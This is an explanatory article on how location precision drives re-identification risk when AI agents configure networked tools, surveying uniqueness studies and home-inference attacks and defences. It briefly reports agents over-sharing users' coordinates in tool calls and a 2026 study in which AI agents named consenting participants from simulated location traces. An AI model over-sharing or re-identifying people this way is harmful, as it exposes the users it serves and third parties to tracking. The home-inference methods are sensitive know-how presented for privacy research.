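# Location precision and re-identification risk when AI agents configure networked tools

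## What a coordinate in a settings field gives away

Location precision is how finely a location is specified, such as by country, by town, or by coordinates with a given number of decimal places. Re-identification means linking a person's identity to data that had the name removed or never included one. Greater precision makes this easier because a finer location fits fewer people, and a fine enough location fits a single household. AI agents carry out tasks for users by calling tools, editing settings and running software. The problem predates AI, but agents now encounter it in routine work because many networked tools (software and devices that send data to a server or a public map) require a location at setup.

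A user might ask an agent to set up a home receiver for aircraft signals. Aircraft broadcast their positions by radio through a system called ADS-B, and hobbyists forward the signals to websites that map air traffic live. One of these sites, ADS-B Exchange, has receiver owners edit LATITUDE and LONGITUDE lines in a small text file and asks for five decimal places. The sample values, which mark a spot in the open Atlantic, have six. For another site, Flightradar24, a Raspberry Pi tutorial shows a sign-up screen where users enter coordinates with up to four decimal places and a working email address.

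ADS-B Exchange uses a receiver's coordinates for multilateration, which locates an aircraft by comparing when one signal reaches several receivers. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a one-kilometre error in a receiver's stated position can throw the timing off by about three microseconds. Owners whose receivers fail to synchronise are advised to re-check their coordinates.

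An agent setting up a home air sensor faces a very similar question, with much less reason to answer it exactly. PurpleAir sells sensors whose readings appear on a public map, and the owner drags a marker to where the sensor should appear. According to PurpleAir's *Setting a Sensor's Location (No Man's Land)*, the marker may go wherever is convenient. A marker close to the sensor gets a higher "Position Rating", but the air readings are the same either way.

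### What the agent can put in the field

An agent on the user's main computer can usually find a location to enter in a settings field. The computer maker Raspberry Pi recommends running OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own machines, on a separate Raspberry Pi, because on the main computer it can access reminders, email and the browser that stores passwords. The email probably includes a delivery address, which any mapping service can convert into the coordinates of a particular building.

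OpenClaw can also request the position of a paired phone or computer, though this feature is off by default. The sample reply in OpenClaw's *Location command* gives latitude and longitude to five decimal places, with a stated accuracy of 12.5 metres. If an Android user turns off precise location, the phone returns coordinates on a 2 km grid with slowly changing random offsets and reports an uncertainty of at least 2,000 metres.

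An agent can also estimate a device's location from its IP address, using databases that several companies keep to match addresses to places. *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) checked four of these databases against 37,302 observations of known position in 175 countries. Depending on the database, the median error was 3 to 16 km on fixed lines and 179 to 207 km on mobile networks. An agent that relies on this source may therefore identify the right town on a home connection but the wrong region on a mobile one.

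An agent does not have to send the most precise location it has. In *Access Is Not Egress*, Das (2026) separates permission to read a location from permission to send it, though this is an individual proposal, not an adopted internet standard. When someone asks an assistant for nearby pharmacies, for example, the phone has an exact position, but the search service can work with just the city or local area. Agents do not reliably observe this distinction. As Fu and Fu (2026) point out in *ArguShield*, a value in an agent's memory is disclosed once the agent copies it into a tool call. *ToolMinimize* (2026) uses the term "over-sharing" for the habit of sending a tool more personal data than it needs.

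### Who receives the value, and for how long

Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues (2013), in *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols*, distinguish the recipient of a message from the intermediaries that pass it along and from observers, who can collect information from it. A settings field can have all three at once. On FlightAware, another flight-tracking site, owners choose how precisely the coverage map shows their station to other people, but the company's staff always see the exact location.

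A location entered once may also go to several companies. The receiver software ADSB.im asks for a location at setup and then feeds every aggregator (a site that pools data from many receivers) that the owner selects. ADSB.im's *A detailed guide to using the web interface* explains that a privacy option for coverage maps is off by default, so the maps may show a rough estimate of the station's position. Turning the option on sends the aggregators a request to opt out, which works only if they honour it.

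Programs can also read the data behind public maps. PurpleAir offers an API, an interface that lets other programs fetch its sensor readings along with the sensors' coordinates. In *Accuracy of Latitude and Longitude on API*, Alisha_Jimenez asked where these coordinates come from and learned that the person who installs the sensor sets them, as accurately as they like. Some installers set them very precisely. In the comments under PurpleAir's *Move Sensor Location and Map Marker*, one owner describes dropping a pin on the exact spot in a satellite view and pasting the coordinates into the registration form.

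People have little reason to revisit the location field once it is set. On Sigfox, a network for small low-power devices, coordinates entered by hand "will never change unless edited", according to Sigfox's *Set device location*. A PurpleAir owner who moves a sensor may find a grey marker at the old place until it drops off the map. OpenClaw's phone setting limits later replies but does not retract locations already shared. Someone who shares a position in a chat at least thinks about it at that moment, but a station's coordinates can stay on a public map for years after the agent that entered them has finished its task.

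### What each decimal place is worth

Latitude measures distance north or south of the equator in degrees, and one degree covers about 111 km everywhere. The Earth is an ellipsoid, not a sphere, as the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *How Far is a Degree?* explains, so this distance varies by about one per cent. Each further decimal place divides it by ten.

The length of a degree of longitude varies more, because the meridians converge towards the poles. It equals the length at the equator multiplied by the cosine of the latitude. OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Precision of coordinates* gives 111 km at the equator, 79 km at 45 degrees and 56 km at 60 degrees. The table uses 40 degrees, roughly the latitude of Madrid or Philadelphia, where the cosine is 0.766.

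| Decimal places | North–south step | East–west step at 40° | Area of one cell at 40° | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 111 km | 85 km | 9,500 km² | a large county |
| 1 | 11 km | 8.5 km | 95 km² | a town and its surroundings |
| 2 | 1.1 km | 850 m | 0.95 km² | a neighbourhood |
| 3 | 111 m | 85 m | 9,500 m² | a city block |
| 4 | 11 m | 8.5 m | 95 m² | one house |
| 5 | 1.1 m | 85 cm | 0.95 m² | a doormat |
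| 6 | 11 cm | 8.5 cm | 95 cm² | the palm of a hand |

The simplest way to coarsen a location, or state it less precisely, is to drop decimals from its coordinates. The number of decimals left determines the size of the cell, the patch of ground that the coordinates stand for. Rounding puts the stated point at the center of the cell, while truncation, which cuts off the extra digits, puts it at a corner. Both hide a person about equally well because the cells are the same size, although truncation can put the point twice as far from the true location. Amateur radio operators coarsen locations with a different grid, whose cells are labeled by letter-and-number codes called grid locators.

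### Precision without accuracy

A location's precision is how finely it is stated, and its accuracy is how close it is to the truth. The coordinates in OpenClaw's sample reply are more precise than they are accurate. The fifth decimal place moves the point in steps of about a metre, but the device reports its position only to within 12.5 metres, so the last digit is mostly noise and the agent could drop it without making the location less useful. Dropping it would add very little privacy, since four decimal places are still enough to identify a house.

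Software can make a rounded coordinate look precise by adding decimals. *The GeoJSON Format* (Butler et al., 2016), the specification of a common file format for map data, notes that programs commonly print six decimals by default, which implies a precision of about 10 centimetres. An agent that rounds 34.495594 to 34.50 may later find 34.500000 in the file, with nothing to show that the number was rounded. GeoJSON has "no concept of uncertainty" and so no standard place to record that a point is approximate. A latitude and longitude field has the same defect. If an agent copies the coordinates from a phone's deliberately approximate reply but leaves out the 2,000 metres of uncertainty that came with them, the tool receives what looks like an exact address, which may well be someone else's.

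The residents of a Kansas farm lived with that last risk for years. In 2002 MaxMind, a company that sells one of the IP databases, needed a default point for addresses it could trace only to the United States. It chose whole degrees of latitude and longitude near the middle of the country, which its database listed to four decimal places, all zeros. The point was in the front yard of a farmhouse. By 2016, according to The Week's *How an internet mapping glitch turned this Kansas farm into digital hell*, more than 600 million IP addresses pointed there. FBI agents, tax collectors, ambulance crews and strangers convinced they had found a scammer came to the door. MaxMind had always advertised the data as accurate to the city or ZIP code. When a reporter told the company what had happened, it moved its default points into bodies of water, but some customers updated their copies of the database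 only every few months.

A bare coordinate has no accuracy radius, but MaxMind's free database now gives one with each estimate. This is a clear improvement, but the radius still isn't safe to rely on. Nabi and colleagues found that the real error exceeded the stated radius in 51 per cent of their observations.

### How many people share a cell

How much a location reveals at a given precision depends on who else matches it. Cooper and colleagues define an anonymity set as the people who share the same attributes, so that a particular observer cannot tell them apart. For a published location, this set starts as everyone who lives in the cell. A related measure is k-anonymity, introduced by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney. The LMU Open Science Center's *Privacy Concepts* explains that a dataset has this property when each person is indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others on a chosen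 set of characteristics.

The size of the set follows from the area of the cell and the population density:

people in the cell ≈ (111.12 km × step in degrees)² × cos(latitude) × people per km²

A coordinate rounded to two decimals identifies a cell 0.01 degrees on each side. At 40 degrees north, the cell measures 1.11 km by 0.85 km, or about 0.95 km². In a city district with 2,000 people per km², it holds about 1,900 people. In open country with 2 people per km², it holds about two, or one farmhouse. A rural cell would have to cover about 950 km², a square about 31 km on a side, to hold 1,900 people.

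Population density affects how many people share a grid cell far more than latitude does. Going from the equator to 60 degrees north halves the cell's area, while going from city to country changes the number of people in it a thousandfold. warren and sagarpreet (2019), in *Blurred Location and variable location privacy*, encountered the same problem when they designed a location picker for Public Lab, a community-science group. Their tool truncates coordinates and draws the resulting square on a map so that users can see whether it covers a handful of people or thousands. Each cell in OpenClaw's 2 km grid covers 4 km², which holds about 8,000 people in the city district and about eight in the country.

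In dense places, a coordinate with three decimals narrows the location to roughly as few people as one with two decimals does in the country. The city cell shrinks to 9,500 m² and about 19 people, perhaps a handful of households. At four decimals the estimate is 0.2 people per cell, which means that most cells are empty and an occupied one contains somebody's home.

The estimate is crude, and its errors mostly understate the risk of re-identification. Half of a cell may be lake or warehouses. People in the same household share an address, so 1,900 people may live in only 700 or 800 homes. Most importantly, the observer usually knows something besides the location. If one resident in a thousand runs an aircraft receiver, anyone looking for the owner of a station on the map has about two candidates in that city cell rather than 1,900.

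Linkage joins outside knowledge to the data by matching something both contain, such as an address, an email account or a user name, to show that they describe the same person. Cooper and colleagues call it correlation. ADS-B Exchange moves stations by five miles on its public synchronisation map and labels each with a nickname that the owner picks, or that an agent picks when it fills in the form. If the true place can be anywhere within five miles, the candidate area is about 200 km², which gives ample protection almost anywhere. The nickname removes much of that protection if the owner also uses it on a forum, next to a first name and a photograph of the aerial.

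### A fixed point, a trace and an aggregate map

Everything so far concerns a single fixed point, such as the marker of a station that never moves, so the area estimate applies directly and a larger cell reduces the risk. Masking, which moves the published point away from the true place, can also work. Both tend to fail when a more precise copy is published elsewhere. If one aggregator shifts a station by five miles and another shows its coordinates to three decimals, the shift doesn't protect an owner whose station is on both maps. Random noise is also weak when a program draws it afresh for every request, because the average of many noisy points approaches the true one. OpenClaw's slowly changing offsets make that harder. The tool's own data may also reveal the location. ADSB.im's live map outlines the area from which the receiver has picked up aircraft, and the antenna is somewhere near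 the middle.

A trace is a series of places and times that belong to one person or device. The area estimate overstates how many people could match a trace, because it counts everyone who fits one place, and hardly any of them will also have been at the next place at the right time. A trace can therefore belong to only one person even if each point is coarse. Because people come home at night, the place where a trace keeps stopping also suggests an address that no single entry states. Das would therefore have a device keep count of earlier releases, since releases that are acceptable individually can together reveal a movement history. An agent that attaches the user's position to every weather request creates such a history without any one request looking excessive.

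An aggregate map, such as a heatmap of running routes, adds up the movements of many people and publishes only the totals. It contains no individual records to re-identify, and it protects each person by combining their movements with other people's. On a country lane, however, the total may come from one jogger, and the map then shows that jogger's route. Where many people run, the map can still expose a place. Das cites the fitness heatmaps that drew attention to activity around military installations. A rule that hides any stretch of road with too few runners would protect the jogger but would not hide a base, where many people run.

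## Phone records and commutes: how few places single a person out

A few points from mobile phone records can be enough to single a person out. A phone company logs the time of each call or text message and the antenna that handled it, which locates the phone only to the area that the antenna serves. De Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013), in *Unique in the Crowd*, studied 15 months of these records for 1.5 million people, with no names attached and times stated to the hour. Four points, each an antenna and an hour, were enough to single out 95 per cent of the people. Two points were enough for about half, as Fiore, Katsikouli and colleagues (2019) note in *Privacy in trajectory micro-data publishing*, a survey of attacks on such data.

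Uniqueness is the share of traces that a given number of points, p, single out. One point might be that somebody was near the main railway station between eight and nine on a certain Tuesday. To compute uniqueness, a program picks a trace at random, draws p points from it, and counts how many traces in the dataset contain all of them. If the count is one, only the original trace matches, so the points single it out. The program repeats this for many traces to find the share singled out.

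Each additional known place and time rules out most of the remaining candidates. In *There goes Wally*, Pyrgelis, Kourtellis and colleagues (2018) counted how many users matched such points in one day of records from a European mobile operator with more than 30 million users. They divided locations into 200-metre cells and time into five-minute steps. Typically, about one user in 100,000 matched a single point, or some 300 people, and about one in ten million matched two points, or about three people.

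### What coarser records change

De Montjoye and colleagues also made their records coarser, by merging neighbouring antennas into larger areas and hours into longer periods, and recomputed the uniqueness each time. The results fit a short formula:

ε = α − (v × h)^β

Here ε is the uniqueness, from 0 to 1, v is the number of antennas in one area, and h is the number of hours in one time step. Both v and h equal 1 in the original records. Fitting the formula to the data gives the constants α and β. At the original resolution, the formula reduces to ε = α − 1, so a uniqueness of 0.95 means α is 1.95. The exponent β is roughly 0.1 and gets smaller as the observer knows more points.

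The paper summarises this by saying that uniqueness decays with about the 1/10 power of the resolution. Ten to the power of −0.1 is 0.79, so records that are ten times coarser keep roughly 80 per cent of their uniqueness, and 95 per cent becomes about 75. The formula gives a slightly lower figure. With β at 0.1, ε is 1.95 − 1.26 = 0.69, or 73 per cent of the original 0.95.

The 1/10-power summary works for the first tenfold coarsening and then becomes misleading. Merging seven antennas and seven hours makes the records 49 times coarser. A 1/10-power decay would leave 64 per cent of the traces unique, but the share measured in the paper was less than 40 per cent.

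The rate of decay also varies between datasets. In the one-day records of Pyrgelis and colleagues, four points singled out 95 per cent of users at five-minute steps but only 35 per cent at one-hour steps, a much steeper fall than the 1/10 power predicts for a twelvefold coarsening of time. Enlarging the cells from 200 metres to 1 kilometre had far less effect, lowering the figure from 95 to 92 per cent. Extra points undid much of the protection from coarsening either time or place. With ten known points, 81 per cent of users were still unique at one-hour steps, and 64 per cent were still unique with 25-kilometre cells. Ten-point uniqueness fell to 1 per cent only when 125-kilometre cells were combined with one-hour steps.

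An agent that rounds a user's coordinates to a kilometre but sends them every few minutes with an exact time still exposes the time, which is the more revealing part of each point.

### Home and work as a pair

Some places in a person's location trace, such as home and work, are much easier to learn than where they were at a random time. Golle and Partridge (2009), in *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs*, asked how many US workers share the same home area and the same work area. Their figures come from a US Census Bureau programme that records where people live and work, and cover 103 million workers in 42 states in 2004. The bureau publishes synthetic records instead of the raw ones. The synthetic records preserve how many people commute between each pair of areas, and three separately generated versions gave nearly identical results.

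The table shows the size of a worker's anonymity set when an observer knows both areas. A census block is usually a city block in towns but can cover many square kilometres in the country. A census tract is roughly comparable to a ZIP code.

| Precision of home and work | Median | Smallest 10% of sets, at most | Smallest 5% of sets, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census block | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Census tract | 21 | 3 | 1 |
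| County | 34,980 | 446 | 92 |

Most workers are the only person with their pair of home and work census blocks. At tract level, the median worker is one of 21 people with the same pair, but 24 per cent of workers share theirs with at most four others. Golle and Partridge conclude that when both places can be worked out from a location trace, locations must be coarsened to about the size of a county to keep people anonymous.

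Either tract alone would be fairly safe to disclose. The median home tract has 1,479 resident workers, and the median work tract has 951 people working in it. But the 64,881 home tracts and 52,852 work tracts form about 3.4 billion possible pairs, or 33 for every worker in the data. If people chose jobs without regard to distance, almost everyone would have a unique pair. The median worker is instead one of 21 with the same pair, because people tend to work near home and in a limited number of business districts. This clustering gives little protection to people who commute in an unusual direction.

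The same arithmetic explains why two coarse places can identify someone better than one finer place. In the earlier example of a city district, a two-decimal cell holds about 1,900 people and a three-decimal cell about 19. Suppose 950 of the 1,900 go out to work, spread evenly over 100 other two-decimal cells. Knowing both the home cell and the work cell then leaves nine or ten people, half as many as the three-decimal cell. Workplaces can distinguish people who live on the same street, which a third decimal in the home location would not do.

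### A unique trace has no name on it

*Unique in the Crowd* measured how often points match only one trace, without identifying anyone by name. *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization* (2018) raises this objection to a later study by de Montjoye and other colleagues, in which four purchases singled out 90 per cent of 1.1 million credit card users. A dataset usually covers only part of the population, so a person who is unique in it may share the same details with someone outside it. Even someone unique in the whole population stays anonymous until the observer finds the same details in a source that includes names, such as an electoral roll.

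The way researchers compute uniqueness makes the second problem look easier than it is. They draw the known points from the trace itself, so the points are certain to match. A real observer's points may not match exactly, because a photograph is tagged two streets away or a post is written twenty minutes after the event. Fiore and colleagues call the standard set-up a best case for the attacker and describe a large test without that advantage, in which Wang and colleagues tried to link the phone records of more than two million subscribers to social-network and check-in data from some of the same people. Existing methods were right well under 20 per cent of the time, even with tens of points, and a new method designed for such mismatches reached 40 per cent at best. *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (2018), another survey, also puts the best existing algorithms at 20 per cent,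 probably from the same test, and notes that this is far below the theoretical figures.

Golle and Partridge accept that a unique pair may not lead to a name, but they don't think a publisher should rely on that. Nobody can list every other source an observer will have, so they assume that if a unique link exists, someone will find it. This seems the right assumption for data that can't be recalled once released, but it would be a poor forecast of how many people an attacker will actually name. Most of the dispute comes from treating the number of people with a unique pair as if it were the number an attacker will name.

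### Does a larger crowd help?

Larger datasets can test the objection that people may have doubles outside the sample. El Emam and colleagues had estimated that four points would single out about 1 per cent of people in a population of some 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, checked this with three months of phone records from a million people. Each point gave the hour and an area of about 1 km², roughly as precise as a coordinate with two decimals. As they enlarged the sample from 100,000 people to a million, the share singled out by three points fell only from 98 to 93 per cent. Four points still singled out 98 per cent of the million.

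El Emam's estimate was so low because the method assumes that every trace is either truly unique or identical to exactly one other. Farzanehfar and colleagues tried it on a sample of 200,000 from a population of one million, in which two points singled out 86 per cent. In a one-in-five sample, a trace with one double looks unique 80 per cent of the time because its double is missing. Under the method's assumption, 30 per cent of traces being truly unique would produce the 86 per cent seen in the sample, so the method predicts 30 per cent for the full million. The measured figure was about 70 per cent. Real traces partly resemble each other but are rarely exact copies, so enlarging the sample produces fewer matches than the method predicts.

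Farzanehfar and colleagues had to extrapolate to estimate uniqueness among 60 million people. Using a statistical model of when people use their phones, how often, and from which antennas, they estimated uniqueness with four points at 93 per cent. They also proved that uniqueness declines more slowly as the dataset grows, so extending the last measured stretch as a straight line gives a lower bound of 22 per cent with four points and 87 per cent with five. The model's estimate depends on its inputs. Across 63 variations at 20 million people, four-point uniqueness averaged 88 per cent, with a low of 43 per cent. The proof also assumes that people move independently, which couples and families do not. Even so, all of these results are well above 1 per cent.

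Pyrgelis and colleagues searched records of more than 30 million users, so they didn't need to extrapolate. Four points singled out 95 per cent of users, which shows that a crowd of national size doesn't protect people by itself. The figure was 35 per cent when times were recorded in one-hour steps, so the result still depends on precise times, at least when the records cover only a day. People who moved around more were also easier to single out. Users whom three points always singled out had visited about 17 places that day, compared with five or six for users who were almost never singled out.

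A newer test shows why sample size matters when reading such figures. In *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025) examined a public dataset of 100,000 phone users in Japan over 75 days. Its publishers had replaced coordinates and dates with numbered grid cells and numbered days. The researchers identified the city as Nagoya from the density of the traces, and the start date as 15 September 2019 from the pattern of public holidays. A typhoon that kept people at home on day 27 confirmed the date. Two points then singled out 97 per cent of users, and 68 per cent had a pair of home and work locations that no other user in the dataset shared.

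That 68 per cent is far above the 5 per cent that Golle and Partridge found for census tracts. Smaller grid cells explain part of the difference. But the Japanese dataset also leaves out most of the city's residents, many of whom would share a pair with someone in it, so the objection about doubles applies strongly here. Mishra and colleagues chose not to link any trace to a person.

| Study | People | Period | Place and time steps | Unique with two points | Unique with four points |
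|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Montjoye and colleagues | 1.5 million | 15 months | antenna, 1 hour | about 50% | 95% |
| Farzanehfar and colleagues | 1 million | 3 months | about 1 km², 1 hour | 69% | 98% |
| Pyrgelis and colleagues | over 30 million | 1 day | 200 m, 5 minutes | 35% | 95% |
| Mishra and colleagues | 100,000 | 75 days | 500 m, 30 minutes | 97% | nearly 100% |

Fewer people can be singled out when phone records are sparse. In phone data from the Chinese city of Shenzhen, *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75 per cent of people and that adding more points never raised the share much above 80 per cent. A phone that makes few calls leaves few points to match, and only 37 per cent of the city's mobile users called frequently, compared with 80 per cent in similar US data.

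### When researchers did find the person

Whether an observer can link a unique trace to a name depends on what other information is available, and sometimes very little is enough. In 2018 the Australian state of Victoria gave competitors in a data contest three years of records from its public transport cards, covering 15 million cards and nearly two billion taps on and off. Anyone could download the records. Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2019), in *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off*, first looked for their own cards. One author's online account gave the exact time of a morning tap, which matched 48 cards in the dataset. A second tap narrowed the matches to one card. For another author, the number of matches fell from 59 to one.

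The researchers then looked for other people, who agreed to serve as examples. A colleague had once taken the same tram as one of the researchers after an evening seminar. Four other people had tapped on alongside the researcher that night, and the researchers ruled out three of their cards by type and pattern of use. The colleague confirmed that the fourth was theirs, which linked them to the card's other journeys in the dataset. A state politician was easier to identify, having tweeted about train journeys for years. The dataset labelled parliamentary travel passes, and 18 of the tweets matched taps on one of them. Three of those tweets would have been enough to identify the card even if it had been an ordinary one.

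The outside knowledge in these cases was a shared tram ride and some public posts. A former partner or a colleague already knows about rides they shared with the cardholder. This seriously weakens the argument that an attacker needs an identified database. It doesn't show that a stranger could identify the holders of most of the 15 million cards, which Culnane and colleagues did not attempt.

Less precise times would have helped somewhat. In one week of the data, with stops included, two taps singled out more than 60 per cent of cards when times were rounded to five minutes, and three taps singled out almost 30 per cent when only the date was kept. The neighbouring state of New South Wales had avoided the problem in 2016 by publishing only the number of taps at each place in each quarter-hour, with random noise added.

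AI agents can now do some of the searching. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, recruited 43 consenting people in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of phone positions around each person's real home and, if they had one, workplace. Agents then looked for the names using only public web pages and registers. The agents named 18 people correctly and one wrongly. Each attempt cost $2.24 and took 17 minutes on average. The researchers checked manually and found that only 25 of the 43 could be named from public sources. People listed in a public residential register were easier to find, while a building with many households could stop the search.

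The agents did not need to find a second trace of the same person, because directories already list home addresses beside names. Once an observer has the address, the mismatches that undermined the large linking test hardly matter. The study is small, and its simulated positions may point to an address more clearly than real ones would. It also shows that uniqueness is a limited measure of risk, since someone in a large apartment block can have a trace that nobody else shares and still be hard to name.

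### Applying the results to a fixed station

The 1/10-power decay does not apply to a station that stays in one place. Removing one decimal from its coordinates puts about a hundred times as many people in its cell, if the surrounding area has the same population density. Rounding therefore protects a station owner much better than it protects someone whose movements are recorded. It would be a mistake for an agent to use research on movement traces, which found that rounding barely helps, as a reason to leave a home sensor at five decimals.

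Someone observing an anonymous trace has to work out which place is home, but an exact marker for a home station already shows it. If the observer can then look up the address in a residential register, the danger is clear without any measure of uniqueness.

The result for home and work pairs does apply once a second place is known. Suppose an agent sets up a receiver at the user's house and later an air sensor at the office, listing both under the same user name with coordinates to two decimals. Each marker alone might match a thousand people or more, but together they form a pair much like those Golle and Partridge studied, where the median pair at census tract level was shared by 21 people. An employer's name in the owner's public profile would have a similar effect. The agent therefore has to consider what is already public under that name when it chooses the precision of a new entry.

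If an agent updates the location field whenever the user's laptop changes networks, the entries become a trace, and the figures for phone records begin to apply. Giving every update a new identifier protects the user only partly. In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of GPS Trip Data to Trajectory-User Linking Attacks*, Ströbl and Kapp (2025) took two sets of GPS trips without user identifiers and regrouped many of the trips by person. They used likely homes, trips that began where another had just ended, and places that few other people visited. The risk varied widely between users and was highest for those who often went to such places.

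## Driving traces: finding the home and testing what hides it

A few known places and times can single out a trace, but a stranger who has only the trace must still link it to a name. The home is the natural starting point, because people return there most nights and directories list residents by address. Home-location inference means estimating where someone lives from places and times recorded for another purpose. In *Inference Attacks on Location Tracks*, Krumm (2007) tried it on real drivers, looked up who lived at the estimated homes, and measured how much deletion, rounding or noise it took to make the estimates fail.

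The 172 drivers were people from Microsoft, where Krumm worked, and their adult family members. Each put a GPS receiver on the dashboard for at least two weeks in return for a 1 in 100 chance of winning a $200 music player. The receiver typically logged a position every six seconds and stopped logging when the car stopped. Krumm removed the names from the data but kept a label that tied each driver's points together. The drivers had given their names and home addresses in a survey, so Krumm could check every guess.

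### Four ways to estimate a home

The simplest of Krumm's four methods assumes that the last stop of the day is usually home. It takes the car's last stop before 3 a.m. each day and finds the median latitude and longitude over all the days, so a night or two away makes little difference. The "weighted median" method assumes that a car spends more time at home than anywhere else. It weights each point by the time until the next one, so a point logged when the car parks at 8 p.m. counts for twelve hours if the car next moves at 8 a.m., while a point logged on the motorway counts for a few seconds.

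"Largest cluster" groups stops that lie close together and picks the group with the most points. "Best time" uses the drivers' real addresses to estimate what times of day people tend to be at home, then uses only the points that each driver's receiver logged at the likeliest times.

| Method | Median error | Correct addresses (of 172) | Correct names (of 172) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last destination | 60.7 m | 22 | 8 |
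| Weighted median | 66.6 m | 20 | 9 |
| Largest cluster | 66.6 m | 19 | 9 |
| Best time | 2,390 m | 6 | 2 |

Krumm calls "best time" the most principled of the four, but it did worst by a wide margin. Bad training data may partly explain this. To learn when drivers were at home, Krumm used a reverse geocoder, software that turns coordinates into a street address, and compared the results with the drivers' own addresses. Only 1.2 per cent of the points matched. People spend far more time at home than that, so the geocoder was probably wrong most of the time.

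An error of 60 metres is about three or four houses on a suburban street. The estimate usually falls in the right neighbourhood and often on the right street, but the best method gave the correct address for only 22 drivers.

### From a coordinate to a name

Krumm looked up each estimated home in a free online phone directory and took the nearest listing. The two most successful methods each correctly named nine drivers, or about 5 per cent. Krumm counted a listing as correct if it had the driver's initial and surname, or if it named the driver and someone else at the same address.

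The directory would have limited the result even if every home estimate had been exact. When Krumm searched it for the drivers' true addresses, it listed only 33 per cent of the drivers at their own address. It did not contain the addresses of another 43 per cent. For 11 per cent it gave a different name, possibly that of a previous resident. The remaining 13 per cent lived in multi-unit buildings, where the listings usually omitted the driver.

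Even a perfect estimate of every home would therefore have named only about 57 of the 172 drivers. Krumm's best methods named nine, or 16 per cent of those 57. Most of the others were missed because the trace didn't lead to the right address. Geocoders of the time worked out house numbers by assuming that houses were evenly spaced between two street corners, which they often aren't. Some drivers parked away from home, and a receiver could lose its signal if the driver went straight into a garage.

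Krumm expected both the directories and the geocoders to improve, because they have many harmless uses. The attacker also had no way to tell the nine correct names from the wrong ones.

### How much Krumm had to hide

The directory was so incomplete that Krumm judged the defences by correct addresses instead of names, starting from the 22 that the best method had found. Krumm tested three defences:

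- **Cloaking** deleted every point inside a large circle around the home. Anyone who worked out the position of a circle centred on the home could find the home too, so Krumm put the centre at a random spot nearby.
- **Rounding** moved each point to the nearest point on a square grid.
- **Noise** moved each point a random distance in a random direction, with a new draw for every point.

| Defence | Strongest setting tested | Correct addresses remaining |
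|---|---|---|
| Cloaking | circle with a radius of 2,000 m | 0, for the last-destination method |
| Rounding | grid with 5,000 m spacing | 0, for all four methods |
| Noise | standard deviation of 5,000 m | 1 for three methods, 0 for largest cluster |

Noise never protected everyone, even at 5 km, because the home-finding methods combine many points and much of the noise cancels out. Rounding and cloaking did protect everyone, but the amounts needed are uncertain because Krumm tested widely spaced settings. The next smaller cloaking circle tested had a radius of 1,000 metres, and the next finer rounding grid had a spacing of 2,000 metres.

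Requiring zero correct addresses is also a very strict test, because a single chance match fails it. If 172 homes are scattered at random over a 2 km grid, each grid point covers 4 km², and on average about 0.5 homes will be within 60 metres of a grid point. Rounding barely moves the location of a home that close, so a lookup may return the right address by accident. The 5 km result is therefore a cautious upper figure, and rounding to 2 km already gives a driver a good deal of protection.

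Coordinates given to two decimal places have steps of about 1.1 km, which would probably leave a few drivers in Krumm's dataset exposed. One decimal place gives steps of about 11 km, more than twice the spacing that protected all of them.

The three defences also do different amounts of damage to the data. A traffic survey can do without the few hundred metres around each driver's home, because it pools many drivers and speeds on residential streets matter little to its results. Heavy rounding or noise would make it hard to tell which road a car was on. Recording less often is another option. Krumm cites an earlier study by Hoh and colleagues, in which lengthening the interval between points from one minute to four cut the home identification rate from 85 to 40 per cent.

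### Why more traces narrow the estimate

Each of Krumm's methods returns a single point and gives no indication of how far to trust it. Legramanti (2019), in *Bayesian Analysis of Privacy Attacks on GPS Trajectories*, treats the home as an unknown whose probability changes with the evidence. The observer begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to every place where the home might be. The observer then asks how likely each published trace would be if the home were at a given place, and multiplies:

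P(home | traces) ∝ P(home) × P(trace 1 | home) × … × P(trace n | home)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the result is called the posterior. Suppose there are only two possible houses, equally likely at first. If a trace is three times as likely to come from the first house as from the second, the odds become 3 to 1 in favor of the first. Five such traces raise the odds to 243 to 1, although none is strong evidence by itself.

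Legramanti measures privacy by the mean square error, the average squared distance between the observer's estimate and the true home. This error comes from variance and bias. Variance is how widely the estimate scatters, and it shrinks as traces accumulate. If one trace locates a home to within about 100 metres, 25 independent traces locate it to within about 20. Bias is a consistent error in one direction, such as when someone always parks round the corner from home, and more traces don't remove it.

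To test defences, Legramanti simulated random walks starting from a home, then deleted the part of each walk nearest the home. One defence used a version of Krumm's off-centre circle and kept the same circle for every walk. The other centred its circle on the home and drew a new radius for each walk. With 50 walks and about the same amount of deletion, the observer's squared error in locating the home was 5 to 38 times as large with the fixed circle as with the changing one. But under both defences the error fell towards zero as the number of walks grew, and an attack on 50 walks took about a second on an ordinary laptop.

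Legramanti argues that a defence that can't hide the start of a random walk is unlikely to work on human movement, which is much more regular. The same problem affects fitness apps that hide the ends of a route.

With real traces, more data does not always improve results as predictably as the formula suggests. In *Comparison of home detection algorithms using smartphone GPS data*, Verma, Mittal and colleagues (2024) compared five methods on eight phone datasets and concluded that continuity in time and space matters more than the overall size of the data. An agent that reports a user's position at regular intervals produces data that suits these methods.

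In *Design and Validation of a Grid-based Home Detection via Stay-Time (GHOST) Software*, Recalde, Sameen and colleagues (2026) tested a newer method that looks for the small grid square where a person stays longest at night. Its mean error was 22 metres for ten volunteers but 787 metres for a test group drawn from 377 people in the Boston area. Five older methods did worse on both datasets, and in Boston some had mean errors of hundreds of kilometres. A few very large errors can dominate a mean, so these figures aren't comparable with Krumm's medians.

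The same study also casts doubt on deleting everything recorded at night as a precaution. When Recalde and colleagues did this, their software switched to daytime points from weekends and became more accurate. The mean error fell to 382 metres in Boston and to 14 metres among the volunteers, although two of the ten volunteers no longer had enough data for an estimate.

### Noise with a stated guarantee

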